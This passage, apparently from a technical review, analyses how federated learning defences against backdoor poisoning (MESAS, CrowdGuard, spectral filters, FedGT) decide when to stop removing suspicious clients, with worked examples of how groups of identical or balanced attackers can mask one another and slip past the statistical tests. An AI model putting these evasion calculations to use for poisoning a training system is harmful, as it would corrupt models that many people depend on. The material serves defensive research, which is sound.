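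The t-test has the opposite weakness, because it reacts more strongly to larger groups. With ten distances on each side, and honest clients that hardly vary, $k$ identical attackers above the median give

$$t=3\sqrt{\frac{k}{10-k}}$$

A lone attacker never gets $t$ above 1, even with a value a million times larger than everyone else's, because that value raises the standard error as fast as it raises the mean. Levene's test has similar limits. With two lists, it is a t-test on each entry's distance from the centre of its own list, so its results fit on the same scale.

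The next table applies these formulas to a round of 20 clients. A t-test or Levene's test needs a value of at least 3.92 to be significant at 0.001, and 4.97 at 0.0001.

| Identical attackers | Standard deviations from the mean | t-test | Levene's test, centred on the median | Levene's test, centred on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
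| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | no limit | no limit |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adds little. If the honest clients' distances are alike on both sides, its p-value is 0.002 with eight attackers and falls below 0.001 only with nine.

If the server centres Levene's test on the median, as standard software does, a group of two, three, four or six identical attackers triggers none of MESAS's four checks at a significance level of 0.001. At 0.0001, neither does a group of seven. Extra measurements do not help if the attackers' values stay together on each of them, because the same limits apply to every set of 20 values. Centring the test on the mean detects nearly all of these groups, and at 0.0001 it misses only a pair of attackers.

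Real attackers are rarely identical and honest clients do vary, so the table describes a limiting case. Still, it suggests that a defence that copes with nine attackers may not cope with fewer. Krauß and Dmitrienko used as many attackers as the majority assumption allows, which is the hardest case for plain averaging but the easiest for the t-test.

*CrowdGuard* provides better evidence on this point. Its defence made no errors with any number of attackers from one to nine out of 20, probably because its boxplot and t-test together cover that range. The boxplot can detect up to four identical attackers, because the upper quartile is still an honest value. Five or more identical attackers can exceed the t-test's threshold, which is only 2.88 at CrowdGuard's significance level of 0.01.

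Attackers with different values can also mask one another in the t-test. In the 20-client example, nine attackers produced a $t$ of 3.83 instead of the 9.0 in the table, because three of them were much more extreme than the other six.

Swamping is the reverse problem, in which outliers make normal clients look abnormal. Suppose ten honest clients have values from 0.95 to 1.04, an eleventh has 1.35, and nine attackers have 1.60. The tests correctly find the values lopsided. But the eleventh honest client is closer to the attackers than to the other honest clients, so the clustering groups it with the attackers, producing two clusters of ten. MESAS has no stated rule for a tie. If the server discards the wrong cluster, it keeps nine attackers and one honest client.

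A second honest client near 1.35 would break the tie by giving the attackers' cluster eleven members, and the server would keep that cluster. An honest majority is therefore not enough for this step, because the honest clients also have to be similar enough to form the larger cluster.

Krauß and Dmitrienko concede that an honest outlier like the one in their clean-label test breaks the majority assumption, but when they acted as the attacker, they could not create such a case deliberately.

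### Fewer clients, weaker tests

Each removal leaves less data for the next pass. This limits the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which has a smallest possible p-value for any given number of clients. If eleven clients remain, one is the median and five lie on each side. There are 252 ways to divide ten distances into two lists of five, and only two of them put the five largest distances in one list. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008, so the test cannot be significant at a level of 0.001, whatever the clients have sent.

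| Clients left | Distances on each side | Smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value | Furthest one client can be from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.0002 | 4.4 |
| 17 | 8 | 0.0002 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.0006 | 3.7 |
| 13 | 6 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.008 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.08 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.03 | 2.8 |

The p-value is higher for ten clients than for nine because the two lists cannot separate completely when the number of clients is even. The three-standard-deviation check also stops working at ten clients because no value can then be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

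The t-test has no smallest p-value, but it weakens too. If each list has $m$ distances, the limit for $k$ identical attackers on one side becomes

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,k}{m-k}}$$

With eleven clients left, $m$ is 5, and significance at the 0.001 level now requires a t statistic of 5.04. The statistic can reach at most 1.6 with two attackers, 2.4 with three and 4.0 with four. With Levene's test, centred on the median, it cannot exceed 1.6 for any of these numbers of attackers.

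In MESAS's best runs, the loop ended with exactly the eleven honest clients, which the experimenters know because they chose the attackers. A server that had only the test results could have stopped in the same way with seven honest clients and four identical attackers still in the pool, if it centred Levene's test on the median.

Loss of power can also help honest clients, because a weaker test is less likely to give a significant result when the honest distribution is skewed. But then the loop ends because there is too little data to detect anything, and the operator cannot tell this from a clean result by the p-value.

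### P-values after a removal

The first pass of MESAS tests the values of every client in the round. From the second pass on, it tests only the clients that the clustering kept, and the clustering chose them using the same values. Statisticians call this double dipping. It violates the assumption behind an ordinary p-value that the choice of what to test did not depend on the data.

The error can be large. Splitting 20 values from one normal distribution at the median and running a t-test on the two halves typically gives a $t$ of about 6 and a p-value of about 0.00001, although there is only one group. This happens because the split guarantees a difference, while the test's formula assumes that the groups were defined beforehand.

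Clustering has the same effect. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) generated 2,000 datasets of 100 points with no real groups. They divided each dataset into three clusters using agglomerative clustering, the general method MESAS uses, and then tested whether two of the clusters had different means. The standard test gave far too many false alarms. Clustering one half of the data and testing the other half did not help, because they had to assign the second half's points to clusters using the same values they then tested.

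Their solution is to compare the result only with datasets that would have produced the same clusters. In one of their examples, the distance $\phi$ between two cluster means is 4, and the algorithm would have found the same two clusters for any distance of at least 2.8. The corrected p-value is then

$$p=\frac{P(\phi\ge 4)}{P(\phi\ge 2.8)}$$

where both probabilities assume that the true means are equal. An ordinary test would use only the numerator. If a distance of 2.8 is itself very unlikely without real groups, dividing by its probability makes the p-value much larger.

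This problem most directly affects defences that cluster the updates and then test whether the clusters differ. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) warns that significant differences found this way may only be a result of the clustering. MESAS and CrowdGuard avoid this in their first pass because they test before they cluster. Their later passes are closer to the problem that Chen and Bien (2017), in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*, call "detect-and-forget", removing outliers and then analysing the remaining data as if it were the original dataset.

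Chen and Bien illustrate this with 19 normal points and one outlier. They fitted a line to all 20, removed the point with the most influence on the fit, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the rest. When the outlier was far from the other points, the intervals contained the true line about 95% of the time. As the outlier moved closer, the procedure became more likely to remove a normal point instead, and the intervals contained the true line less often.

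The removal loop can remove honest clients or stop before it has removed all the attackers. In a clean round, a false alarm may lead the server to remove the highest values. If the honest values were normally distributed, the remaining ones have a lower tail but no upper tail, so the next test is more likely to detect asymmetry, and one false removal can lead to another. In a poisoned round, removing the most extreme attackers on one side may leave the others balanced around the median, so the loop stops too early.

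Chen and Bien also explain that if the procedure removes every true outlier along with a few normal points, a correction for the selection can restore valid results. But if outliers remain, even a corrected analysis describes the contaminated data. Adjusting the p-values therefore cannot help the server make up for attackers who look like honest clients.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured how the error depends on the strength of the pattern in the data. They calculated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. The intervals contained the true value only 37% of the time when there was no real difference, 86% when the difference was moderate, and 91% when it was strong. When groups are far apart, almost any sample leads to the same clusters, so choosing them from the data has little effect on the error.

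This is reassuring for attacks like the one in the 20-client example, where the groups are so far apart that small changes in the values would not affect who is removed. It is less so for stealthy attacks, whose values overlap with those of honest clients.

Lowering the significance level to account for multiple tests doesn't solve the selection problem. Neufeld and colleagues simulated selecting the best of several candidates, one of which was truly better than the others, and calculated a 90% interval for the selected candidate. With a Bonferroni correction, the intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected.

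Neither MESAS nor CrowdGuard adjusts its later p-values for earlier removals. The formula from Gao and colleagues tests whether two clusters differ and assumes normally distributed data, while MESAS tests whether the remaining values are symmetric, so the formula would need further work before it could be used there. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) is better suited to repeated removal because it gives valid p-values for every merge in the clustering.

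### When the server can rely on the result

The server can rely on a non-significant pass only if the attackers differ from honest clients on at least one measurement, and mostly in the same direction. This is plausible when the attackers all plant the same backdoor by the same method, but less so when they coordinate so that their deviations cancel out, or when the attack leaves the measurements unchanged.

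Honest clients' values also have to be roughly symmetric and reasonably close together. An operator can check this before deployment by simulating clients with realistic data and counting how often the loop removes a client when there is no attack. The simulated rounds should have as many clients as the real ones, since a skew that isn't significant with 20 clients may be highly significant with 100.

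Enough clients must remain for the tests to be able to reach the chosen significance level. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at 0.001 needs at least 15 clients if the number is odd and 18 if it is even. To check all the tests together, the operator can shift the values of two, four or six honest clients by a known amount and run the pass again. If the tests are still non-significant, they would probably also have missed the same number of real attackers with shifts of that size.

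Finally, the significance level has to suit the number of tests, and earlier removals should have followed clear gaps in the data. A non-significant first pass with 20 clients is therefore a better reason to stop than a non-significant third pass with 11. The requirements can also conflict, because a stricter level prevents false alarms across hundreds of tests, but with so few clients it can make it impossible for a small group of attackers to produce a significant result.

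## Stopping rules with a provable guarantee

A guarantee for a removal loop can limit either how often the server discards honest clients or how far the remaining attackers can move the average. The significance levels in MESAS and CrowdGuard provide neither guarantee, because later passes reuse values that the clustering has already selected, and a non-significant test does not limit the damage that the remaining attackers can do.

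### Looking back before stopping

A loop that stops at its first non-significant test can miss every attacker because of masking. Bernard Rosner's 1983 generalised extreme Studentized deviate (ESD) test makes all its removals provisionally before determining how many of them to keep. The standards body ASTM International publishes a standard for the procedure and describes the procedure as robust to masking.

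The user chooses a maximum number of outliers, $r$. At each step, the test finds the value furthest from the mean of the remaining values, divides its distance by their standard deviation, and sets the value aside. After $r$ steps it has the statistics $R_1,\dots,R_r$, which it compares with the critical values in NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*:

$$R_i=\frac{\max_j|x_j-\bar x|}{s},\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{(n-i)\,t}{\sqrt{(n-i-1+t^2)(n-i+1)}}$$

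Here $t$ is the point that a t-distribution with $n-i-1$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2(n-i+1))$, and $\alpha$ is the significance level. The number of outliers is the largest $i$ for which $R_i>\lambda_i$, even if earlier steps were not significant.

In NIST's example, with 54 values and a maximum of ten outliers, the first two steps are not significant at the 5% level, but the third is (3.179 against a critical value of 3.143). None of the later steps is significant, so the test identifies three outliers. A test that stopped at the first non-significant step would have found none.

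The difference is larger for the 20 clients in the earlier example, where eleven honest clients have values around 1.00, six attackers have values around 1.6 and three other attackers have values around 3.0. The table uses a maximum of nine and a level of 0.05.

| Step | Value set aside | $R_i$ | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 3.00 | **3.26** | 2.65 |
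| 4 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 2.59 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 2.55 |
| 7 | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| 8 | 1.61 | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| 9 | 1.60 | **3.12** | 2.41 |

The ninth step is significant, so the server removes all nine attackers and no honest clients. It would do the same at a significance level of 0.0001, where MESAS removed three attackers or none. The test also detects the balanced attackers that passed all of MESAS's checks. In that case, four attackers have values of 0.5, four have values of 1.5, and twelve honest clients have values near 1. By the eighth step only one attacker is left, and its value is clearly different from the honest ones.

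Setting the maximum too low can leave attackers in the average. With a maximum of eight, the last significant step in the table is the third, so six attackers stay in. Setting it too high does much less harm, because the test can remove fewer clients than the maximum. EnvStats' *Rosner's Test for Outliers*, the documentation for an R function, reports false-alarm rates from 10,000 simulated datasets of each size. With 20 normally distributed values and a nominal rate of 5%, the test declared at least one outlier in 5.3% of clean datasets when the maximum was one, and in 7.6% when it was nine. At a nominal 1%, a maximum of nine gave 1.3%.

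An operator who accepts the majority assumption can therefore set the maximum just below half the clients. The false-alarm rate still depends on honest clients' values being roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for skewed measurements such as MIN.

### Several measurements, or one p-value per client

The ESD test handles one measurement at a time. For the 126 sets of values in a 20-layer network, the Bonferroni correction would set each test's level to 0.05/126, or about 0.0004, which limits false alarms however the measurements are related. Within each test, ESD divides $\alpha$ among the remaining values in the same way.

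Bonferroni protects against even one false removal, which may be stricter than necessary. Losing one honest client while removing nine attackers is usually a good trade. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of removed clients who are honest. It needs a p-value for each client. The server sorts these from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

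$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{kq}{n}$$

where $q$ is the share it will tolerate. It then removes the $k$ clients with the smallest p-values. Suppose that $q$ is 0.1 and that nine of 20 clients have p-values of 0.04, with the rest much higher. The limit for $k=9$ is 0.045, so the server removes all nine. Bonferroni at an overall rate of 0.1 would require p-values of 0.005 or less and would remove nobody.

In a clean round every removal is false, so the share of false removals is 100% whenever the server removes anyone. Keeping the expected share below 10% therefore keeps the chance of any removal below 10%.

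If the server has updates that it knows to be honest, it can calculate these p-values without assuming a normal distribution. It gives every update a score, such as its length, and compares client $i$'s score $s_i$ with the $m$ reference scores $h_1,\dots,h_m$:

$$p_i=\frac{1+\text{number of } j \text{ with } h_j\ge s_i}{m+1}$$

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. If an honest client's score is equally likely to have any rank among the reference scores, its p-value is 0.04 or less at most 4% of the time. The p-values are dependent because all the clients share one set of references, but Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence.

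With $m$ references, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so the method needs a fair number of them. With 24 references, an attacker who exceeds them all gets a p-value of 0.04, which is low enough when there are nine such attackers. Removing a lone attacker would require a p-value of 0.005, and therefore at least 199 references.

The references also have to resemble what honest clients would send in the current round. FedMAST's record of 50 attack-free rounds could supply some, but updates usually shrink as training progresses, so old updates may not resemble current ones. Updates that the server generates from public data may not resemble them either if the clients' own data are more varied.

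### A filter that limits the damage

A limit on false removals alone does not protect against attackers, because a server that never removes anyone satisfies it. The spectral filter is instead based on the damage attackers do. It comes from robust mean estimation, the study of how to estimate an average when some of the data are corrupt.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why looking for individual outliers is not enough. Suppose honest updates differ from their mean by independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. A typical honest update is then about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the mean, or about 3,300$\sigma$ with eleven million parameters. An attacker can shift an update equally far in a single direction without its distance looking unusual. If a tenth of the clients shift their updates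 this far in the same direction, they move the average by about 330$\sigma$. Taking the median of each parameter can also leave an error that grows with $\sqrt d$.

The filter doesn't try to find every attacker. If attackers deviate in random directions, their effects mostly cancel out. To move the average far they have to push in roughly the same direction, and this raises the variance of the updates in that direction. The server can search for it as follows:

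1. Calculate the mean $\mu$ of the remaining updates.
2. Calculate their covariance matrix, $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i(U_i-\mu)(U_i-\mu)^T$, which gives the variance in every direction.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and its eigenvector $v$. The eigenvector is the direction in which the updates vary most, and the eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.
4. If the eigenvalue is below a limit set in advance, stop and use $\mu$.
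5. Otherwise, give each client the score $\tau_i=(v\cdot(U_i-\mu))^2$, its squared distance from the mean along $v$.
6. Remove each client with probability $\tau_i/\tau_{\max}$, then return to step 1.

Each pass always removes the client with the highest score, so the loop must end. Random removal makes it possible to prove that the number of honest clients lost stays limited. As long as attackers account for at least half of the total score, each pass removes at least as many attackers as honest clients on average. In the 20-client example, where there is only one direction, attackers account for 73% of the score in the first pass. That pass would remove three attackers and 1.1 honest clients on average.

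Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, under suitable conditions, randomised filtering keeps at least $1-6\varepsilon$ of the honest points with probability at least two-thirds, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of the data that is corrupt. If 10% of clients are attackers, this guarantees only that at least 40% of the honest clients remain. They report that randomised filtering usually needs only a few passes in practice.

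### Why a low variance means little damage

The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let the honest clients' values have variance $s^2$. A share $e$ of the remaining clients are attackers, and all of them send a value at distance $a$ from the honest mean. The average then shifts by $ea$. The total variance has one part from the spread of the honest values and another from the gap between the two groups:

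$$(1-e)s^2+e(1-e)a^2$$

Suppose the loop stops once this total is at most $2s^2$. Rearranging gives

$$e(1-e)a^2\le(1+e)s^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad ea\le s\sqrt{\frac{e(1+e)}{1-e}}$$

If 10% of clients are attackers, the average can shift by at most about 0.35$s$, and if 40% are, by at most 0.97$s$. Attackers who send different values cannot shift the average further than those who all send the same value, because the spread of their values uses up part of the permitted variance.

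The same argument works with millions of parameters, and the bound does not depend on how many there are. The largest eigenvalue is the highest variance in any direction, so if it is below the limit, the variance along the line from the honest mean to the attackers' mean is too. Honest clients may vary less than $s^2$ in that direction, which lets the attackers add more variance before the total reaches the limit. The bound then rises to $s\sqrt{2e/(1-e)}$, or 0.47$s$ for 10% attackers and 1.15$s$ for 40%.

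These distances are from the mean of the honest clients still in the round. Wrongly removing a tenth of the honest clients can shift that mean by up to another third of $s$.

If we know only a limit on the honest data's variance, no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly $s\sqrt\varepsilon$, however many clients there are. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) proved in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* that iterative filtering achieves the best possible error under this assumption, with close to the best possible dependence on the number of data points.

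### Few clients and many parameters

The server has to know the honest variance or an upper bound on it. In the 20-client example, the honest variance is 0.001. With a stopping limit of 0.002, a simplified filter that removes the highest-scoring client in each pass would discard exactly the nine attackers, because the variance is still 0.028 when one of them is left. But if the operator guessed an honest variance of 0.05 and set the limit to 0.1, the loop would stop after removing the three crude attackers, and the remaining six would raise the average by 0.22. The theorem would still hold, since it allows a shift of 0.23 for that guess, but the guarantee would be of little use.

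Non-IID data raise the true variance of honest clients' updates, so the filter has to tolerate more damage. A more serious problem is that federated learning has far fewer clients than parameters. Without stronger assumptions, the theory requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ data points, or about 110 million clients for eleven million parameters and 10% attackers.

With only 20 clients, independent noise alone produces a largest eigenvalue of about $\sigma^2d/20$, or 550,000$\sigma^2$, even though the true variance in every direction is $\sigma^2$. The server would have to set its limit above this, perhaps at twice that figure, or 1,100,000$\sigma^2$. If two of the clients are attackers who send the same update, and it is no further from the mean than an honest update, the largest eigenvalue is about 1,045,000$\sigma^2$. This is just under the limit, so the loop stops at once and keeps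 both attackers.

The two attackers move the average by about 330$\sigma$ in a direction of their choice, while honest noise moves it by about 0.2$\sigma$ in that direction. The calculation is probably pessimistic, because real updates tend to vary mostly in a limited number of directions, but it shows that the guarantee can offer little protection in a round of 20 clients.

Even a tight bound on the shift would not rule out a backdoor. *Hammer and Anvil* argues that any outlier-detection or robust-averaging defence that allows the model to learn at all must accept a backdoored update if it is close enough to the honest ones. This doesn't prove that such an update will implant the backdoor, but the paper's adaptive attacks broke 13 defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and sometimes with one. The paper proposes adding a second step to such a defence, in which the server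 briefly retrains the model on a small clean dataset after averaging to erase weak backdoors.

### Spectral filters in federated learning

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, adapted a related filter to clients who train for several steps before reporting to the server. They had already used it for training in which workers send a gradient after every step, in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020). (A gradient is the direction and rate at which the prediction error changes as the parameters change.)

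Their server first gives every client a weight of 1. It then tries to reconstruct each update as a weighted average of the others, and scores each client by its reconstruction error in the directions where the errors are largest. If the weighted sum of the scores is above a threshold, the server reduces each client's weight in proportion to its score, removes any client whose weight has fallen below one half, and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops and averages the remaining updates.

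The method tolerates malicious clients up to a quarter of those in the round, so it would not cover the nine out of 20 in the MESAS experiments. The error in the average is at most a constant times $\sigma_0\sqrt{\varepsilon+\varepsilon'}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of malicious clients, $\varepsilon'$ is a safety margin, and

$$\sigma_0^2=\frac{25H^2\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon'}\left(1+\frac{4d}{3K}\right)+28H^2\kappa^2$$

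In this formula, $K$ is the number of clients in the round, $H$ is the number of local training steps, $b$ is the number of examples used in each step, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a gradient computed from a single example. The last term accounts for non-IID data, and $\kappa$ bounds how far any client's true gradient can be from the overall one. The stopping threshold is a multiple of $\sigma_0^2$, so the server needs these quantities, or bounds on them, to set it.

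For 20 clients and eleven million parameters, the bracket is about 733,000. The guarantee is also probabilistic, holding in each round with probability at least $1-\exp(-\varepsilon'^2(1-\varepsilon)K/16)$. Since $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$ cannot exceed a quarter, this lower bound is never above 8% for 20 clients. Data and Diggavi consider much larger systems, where the server samples thousands of clients per round. If every client uses its whole dataset at each step, the term with $d$ disappears and the guarantee holds with certainty, but the error from non-IID data remains.

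Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed the Divide-and-Conquer defence, a more practical variant, after building attacks that cut accuracy by 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier ones. One of these attacks keeps the poisoned update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, so a defence cannot detect it from the distances between updates.

Divide-and-Conquer picks a random subset of the parameters to keep the calculation manageable, then finds the direction in which the updates vary most. It scores the clients along that direction, as the spectral filter does, but then removes a fixed number of the highest-scoring clients, based on an assumed number of attackers. It can repeat this with other random subsets and keep only the clients that are never removed. The bound derived above doesn't apply because no variance limit determines when removal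 stops.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Divide-and-Conquer, like Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, needs an estimate of the number of attackers. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) studied the effect of a wrong estimate in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything. They measure robustness by a number $\kappa$, unrelated to Data and Diggavi's $\kappa$. The squared distance between the server's result and the average of the honest updates must be at most $\kappa$ times the honest updates' average squared distance from that average.

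Let $f$ be the true number of attackers among $n$ clients and $\hat f$ the number that the method is built to withstand. If $\hat f$ is too low, there may be no finite $\kappa$. The trimmed mean shows why. If it drops the three largest values of each parameter and four attackers send enormous ones, the fourth stays in the average and can move it any distance. If $\hat f$ is at least $f$, the best possible guarantee has

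$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}\;\le\;\kappa\;\le\;\frac{84\,\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

The lower limit applies to every method that can withstand $\hat f$ attackers, and Chen and colleagues construct one that meets the upper limit. With 20 clients and four attackers, the lower limit is 0.33 if the estimate is correct and 1.29 if it is nine. With no attackers and an estimate of nine, the lower limit is still 0.82, so a method that prepares for nine attackers performs worse even when there are none.

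They tested this with the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, using 16 clients and attackers who sent random noise. The table gives main-task accuracy for the most and least varied client data in their tests.

| Assumed attackers | No attackers, very varied data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very varied data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
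| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Missing a single attacker was disastrous in both settings. Overestimating the number of attackers led to a loss of about two points when the clients' data were nearly IID, but up to 22 points when their data varied widely.

The result about underestimates doesn't directly apply to rules that never use an estimate. A loop that stops too soon resembles a trimmed mean that drops too few values, but what the remaining attackers can do depends on the stopping rule. The spectral filter, for example, can leave attackers in only if they are close enough to the honest clients to keep the variance low.

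### Testing groups of clients

All these rules require the server to see individual updates, which may reveal facts about a client's data. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides which clients are attackers. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*, propose a compromise based on group testing, a technique for finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples.

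The server assigns clients to overlapping groups and sees only each group's combined model. It tests every combined model for signs of poisoning, then works out which clients, if malicious, would best explain the results. In the paper's smallest example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only the first group tests positive, and the tests are reliable, then clients 2, 3 and 5 are honest and client 1, client 4 or both are malicious. The server would need more groups to distinguish these possibilities. It tests all the groups once and removes the suspects together, so it doesn't need a stopping rule.

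Xhemrishi and colleagues make the trade-off between two kinds of error explicit by defining a misdetection rate for attackers the server keeps and a false-alarm rate for honest clients it removes. Both rates depend on how clients are grouped, how reliable the tests are and which rule is used to interpret the results. The version of FedGT that relies on an estimate of the number of attackers removes fewer honest clients than the other version but misses more attackers. In several of their experiments, FedGT clearly outperformed Multi-Krum.

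These rates are only as reliable as the server's information about how often a group test is wrong, and the server generally lacks that information. Smaller groups make attackers easier to identify but give each client less privacy. The design is for collaborations of up to about 50 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, where some of the data were poisoned before training began. It does not cover attackers who manipulate their updates during training.

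## How honest clients come to be discarded, and the cost

An unusual dataset can change a client's update as much as poisoning does. The server receives only the update, so a hospital that treats rare diseases can look like an attacker. If the hospital's update falls into the smaller cluster, the server removes the hospital. In the next pass, the server compares the remaining clients with a more uniform group, and another honest client may stand out.

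### How one false removal leads to another

Suppose all 20 clients in a round are honest and the server measures the length of their updates. Sixteen have ordinary data, and their updates have lengths of 0.99 (eight clients) or 1.01 (eight clients). The last four have increasingly unusual data, and their updates have lengths of 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 and 3.7. MESAS's three-standard-deviation check, repeated after each removal, removes all four.

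| Pass | Clients | Mean length | Upper limit | Length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.20 | 3.03 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.07 | 1.69 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 18 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.03 | none |

In the first pass, the client at 1.1 is slightly below the mean. Its update does not change, but by the fourth pass it is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and a stricter significance level would not prevent its removal.

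Even if the update of length 3.7 came from an attacker and the first pass was right to remove it, the next three passes would still remove honest clients. The outcome depends on how the lengths are spaced. Four unusual clients with similar lengths would mask one another in this check, as attackers do, though the other tests might still find them.

Such a cascade could explain why MESAS discarded most of the honest updates in the clean-label test, but a single bad split between the two clusters could have had the same effect.

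### Why honest updates resemble poisoned ones

*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detection defences on six datasets to see which differences between clients cause the most trouble. Each round used 25 of 100 clients, and 30% of clients were attackers who split a backdoor trigger among themselves.

Differences in the classes that clients hold impaired detection the most. An honest client with mostly cat pictures returns a model that predicts "cat" too often, much as a backdoored model favours the attacker's chosen answer. CrowdGuard, which had made almost no errors in its developers' tests, could not tell the two apart, and backdoor accuracy stayed above 90%. A network's last layer is especially ambiguous because it reflects both the backdoor and the mix of classes in the client's data.

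CrowdGuard also failed when clients held different amounts of data. An honest client with few examples overfits them, so its model behaves differently from those of other honest clients. Adding different amounts of noise to the clients' images had little effect on most defences.

In the most extreme test, every honest client held a single class and the attackers gave unusual images a wrong label. Each client taught the model one label for its own kind of image, and nobody else had the data to check whether that label was right. FoolsGold was the only defence that worked, because it looks for clients that are too similar and the attackers all used the same kind of images. FLDetector, which is designed on the assumption that honest clients are predictable, rated the attackers as more predictable than the honest clients.

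Researchers often simulate less extreme cases by dividing each class among the clients in random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Lower values of its parameter, $\alpha$, make the shares more uneven. On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped working when $\alpha$ fell below 0.4. Ye and colleagues explain that FLAME treats every client outside the largest cluster as malicious. This helps it catch attackers when the groups overlap, but it also discards honest clients outside that cluster.

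### MESAS when clients hold different classes

MESAS's hardest published test used 20 clients with randomly chosen classes and random numbers of images per class, so some clients had no examples of certain classes. Nine clients planted a pixel-trigger backdoor after 50 clean rounds. The table shows the global model's accuracy after one more round.

| Method | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
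|---|---|---|
| Global model before the round | 36.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all 20 updates | 38.7% | 77.4% |
| Average of the 11 honest updates | 32.5% | 12.7% |
| MESAS | 37.5% | 2.4% |
| FLAME | 25.1% | 79.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 18.1% | 89.6% |
| Median | 17.0% | 52.8% |

MESAS probably beat the honest average by discarding some honest updates. That average was worse than the model the clients started with, so a few very lopsided clients may have been skewing it. Dropping those clients could help in one round but harm the model if repeated every round.

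Krauß and Dmitrienko also tested milder differences, giving each client one main class and fewer images of the others. MESAS reached 65.9% main-task accuracy and 1.4% backdoor accuracy. Both figures matched the honest average to two decimal places, which suggests that MESAS removed exactly the nine attackers, although the paper's text mentions two false positives.

These figures are weak evidence about false removals. Each comes from a single training round with one random split of the data, and the table gives no range across repeated runs. Krauß and Dmitrienko report similar protection against the backdoor when they repeated the harder test in the first training round, and again when they selected 20 clients from 100. They note that detection is less accurate in early rounds because honest clients can move an undertrained model towards different solutions. They also report that changing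 the random seed made little difference, but that check used their default scenario, in which the data are IID.

An independent comparison, *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to MESAS. It tested five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with 20% attackers and ten of 100 clients selected per round. With MESAS, the backdoors worked on an average of 5.2% of triggered images when the data were IID, 18.1% when clients had different amounts of data, and 24.6% when each client had only two classes. The worst result was 31.7%.

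With only ten clients, MESAS could rely only on the t-test and Levene's test, because its other two checks can't detect anything in a group that small. Lyu and colleagues measured backdoor success and accuracy but not false removals, so it is unclear whether MESAS stopped too early or removed the wrong clients.

### How many honest clients the defences discard

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) count false removals in *FedSurrogate*. In their main tests, 16 honest clients and four attackers took part in all 100 rounds, with the data divided at $\alpha = 0.5$. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), with accuracies averaged over three backdoor attacks.

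| Method | Honest updates discarded, CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | none | 90.1% | 69.8% |
| FedSurrogate | 5.2–9.1% | 87.7% | 66.7% |
| FLAME | 31.9% | 83.3% | 56.8% |
| Snowball | 87.6% | 54.9% | 44.9% |

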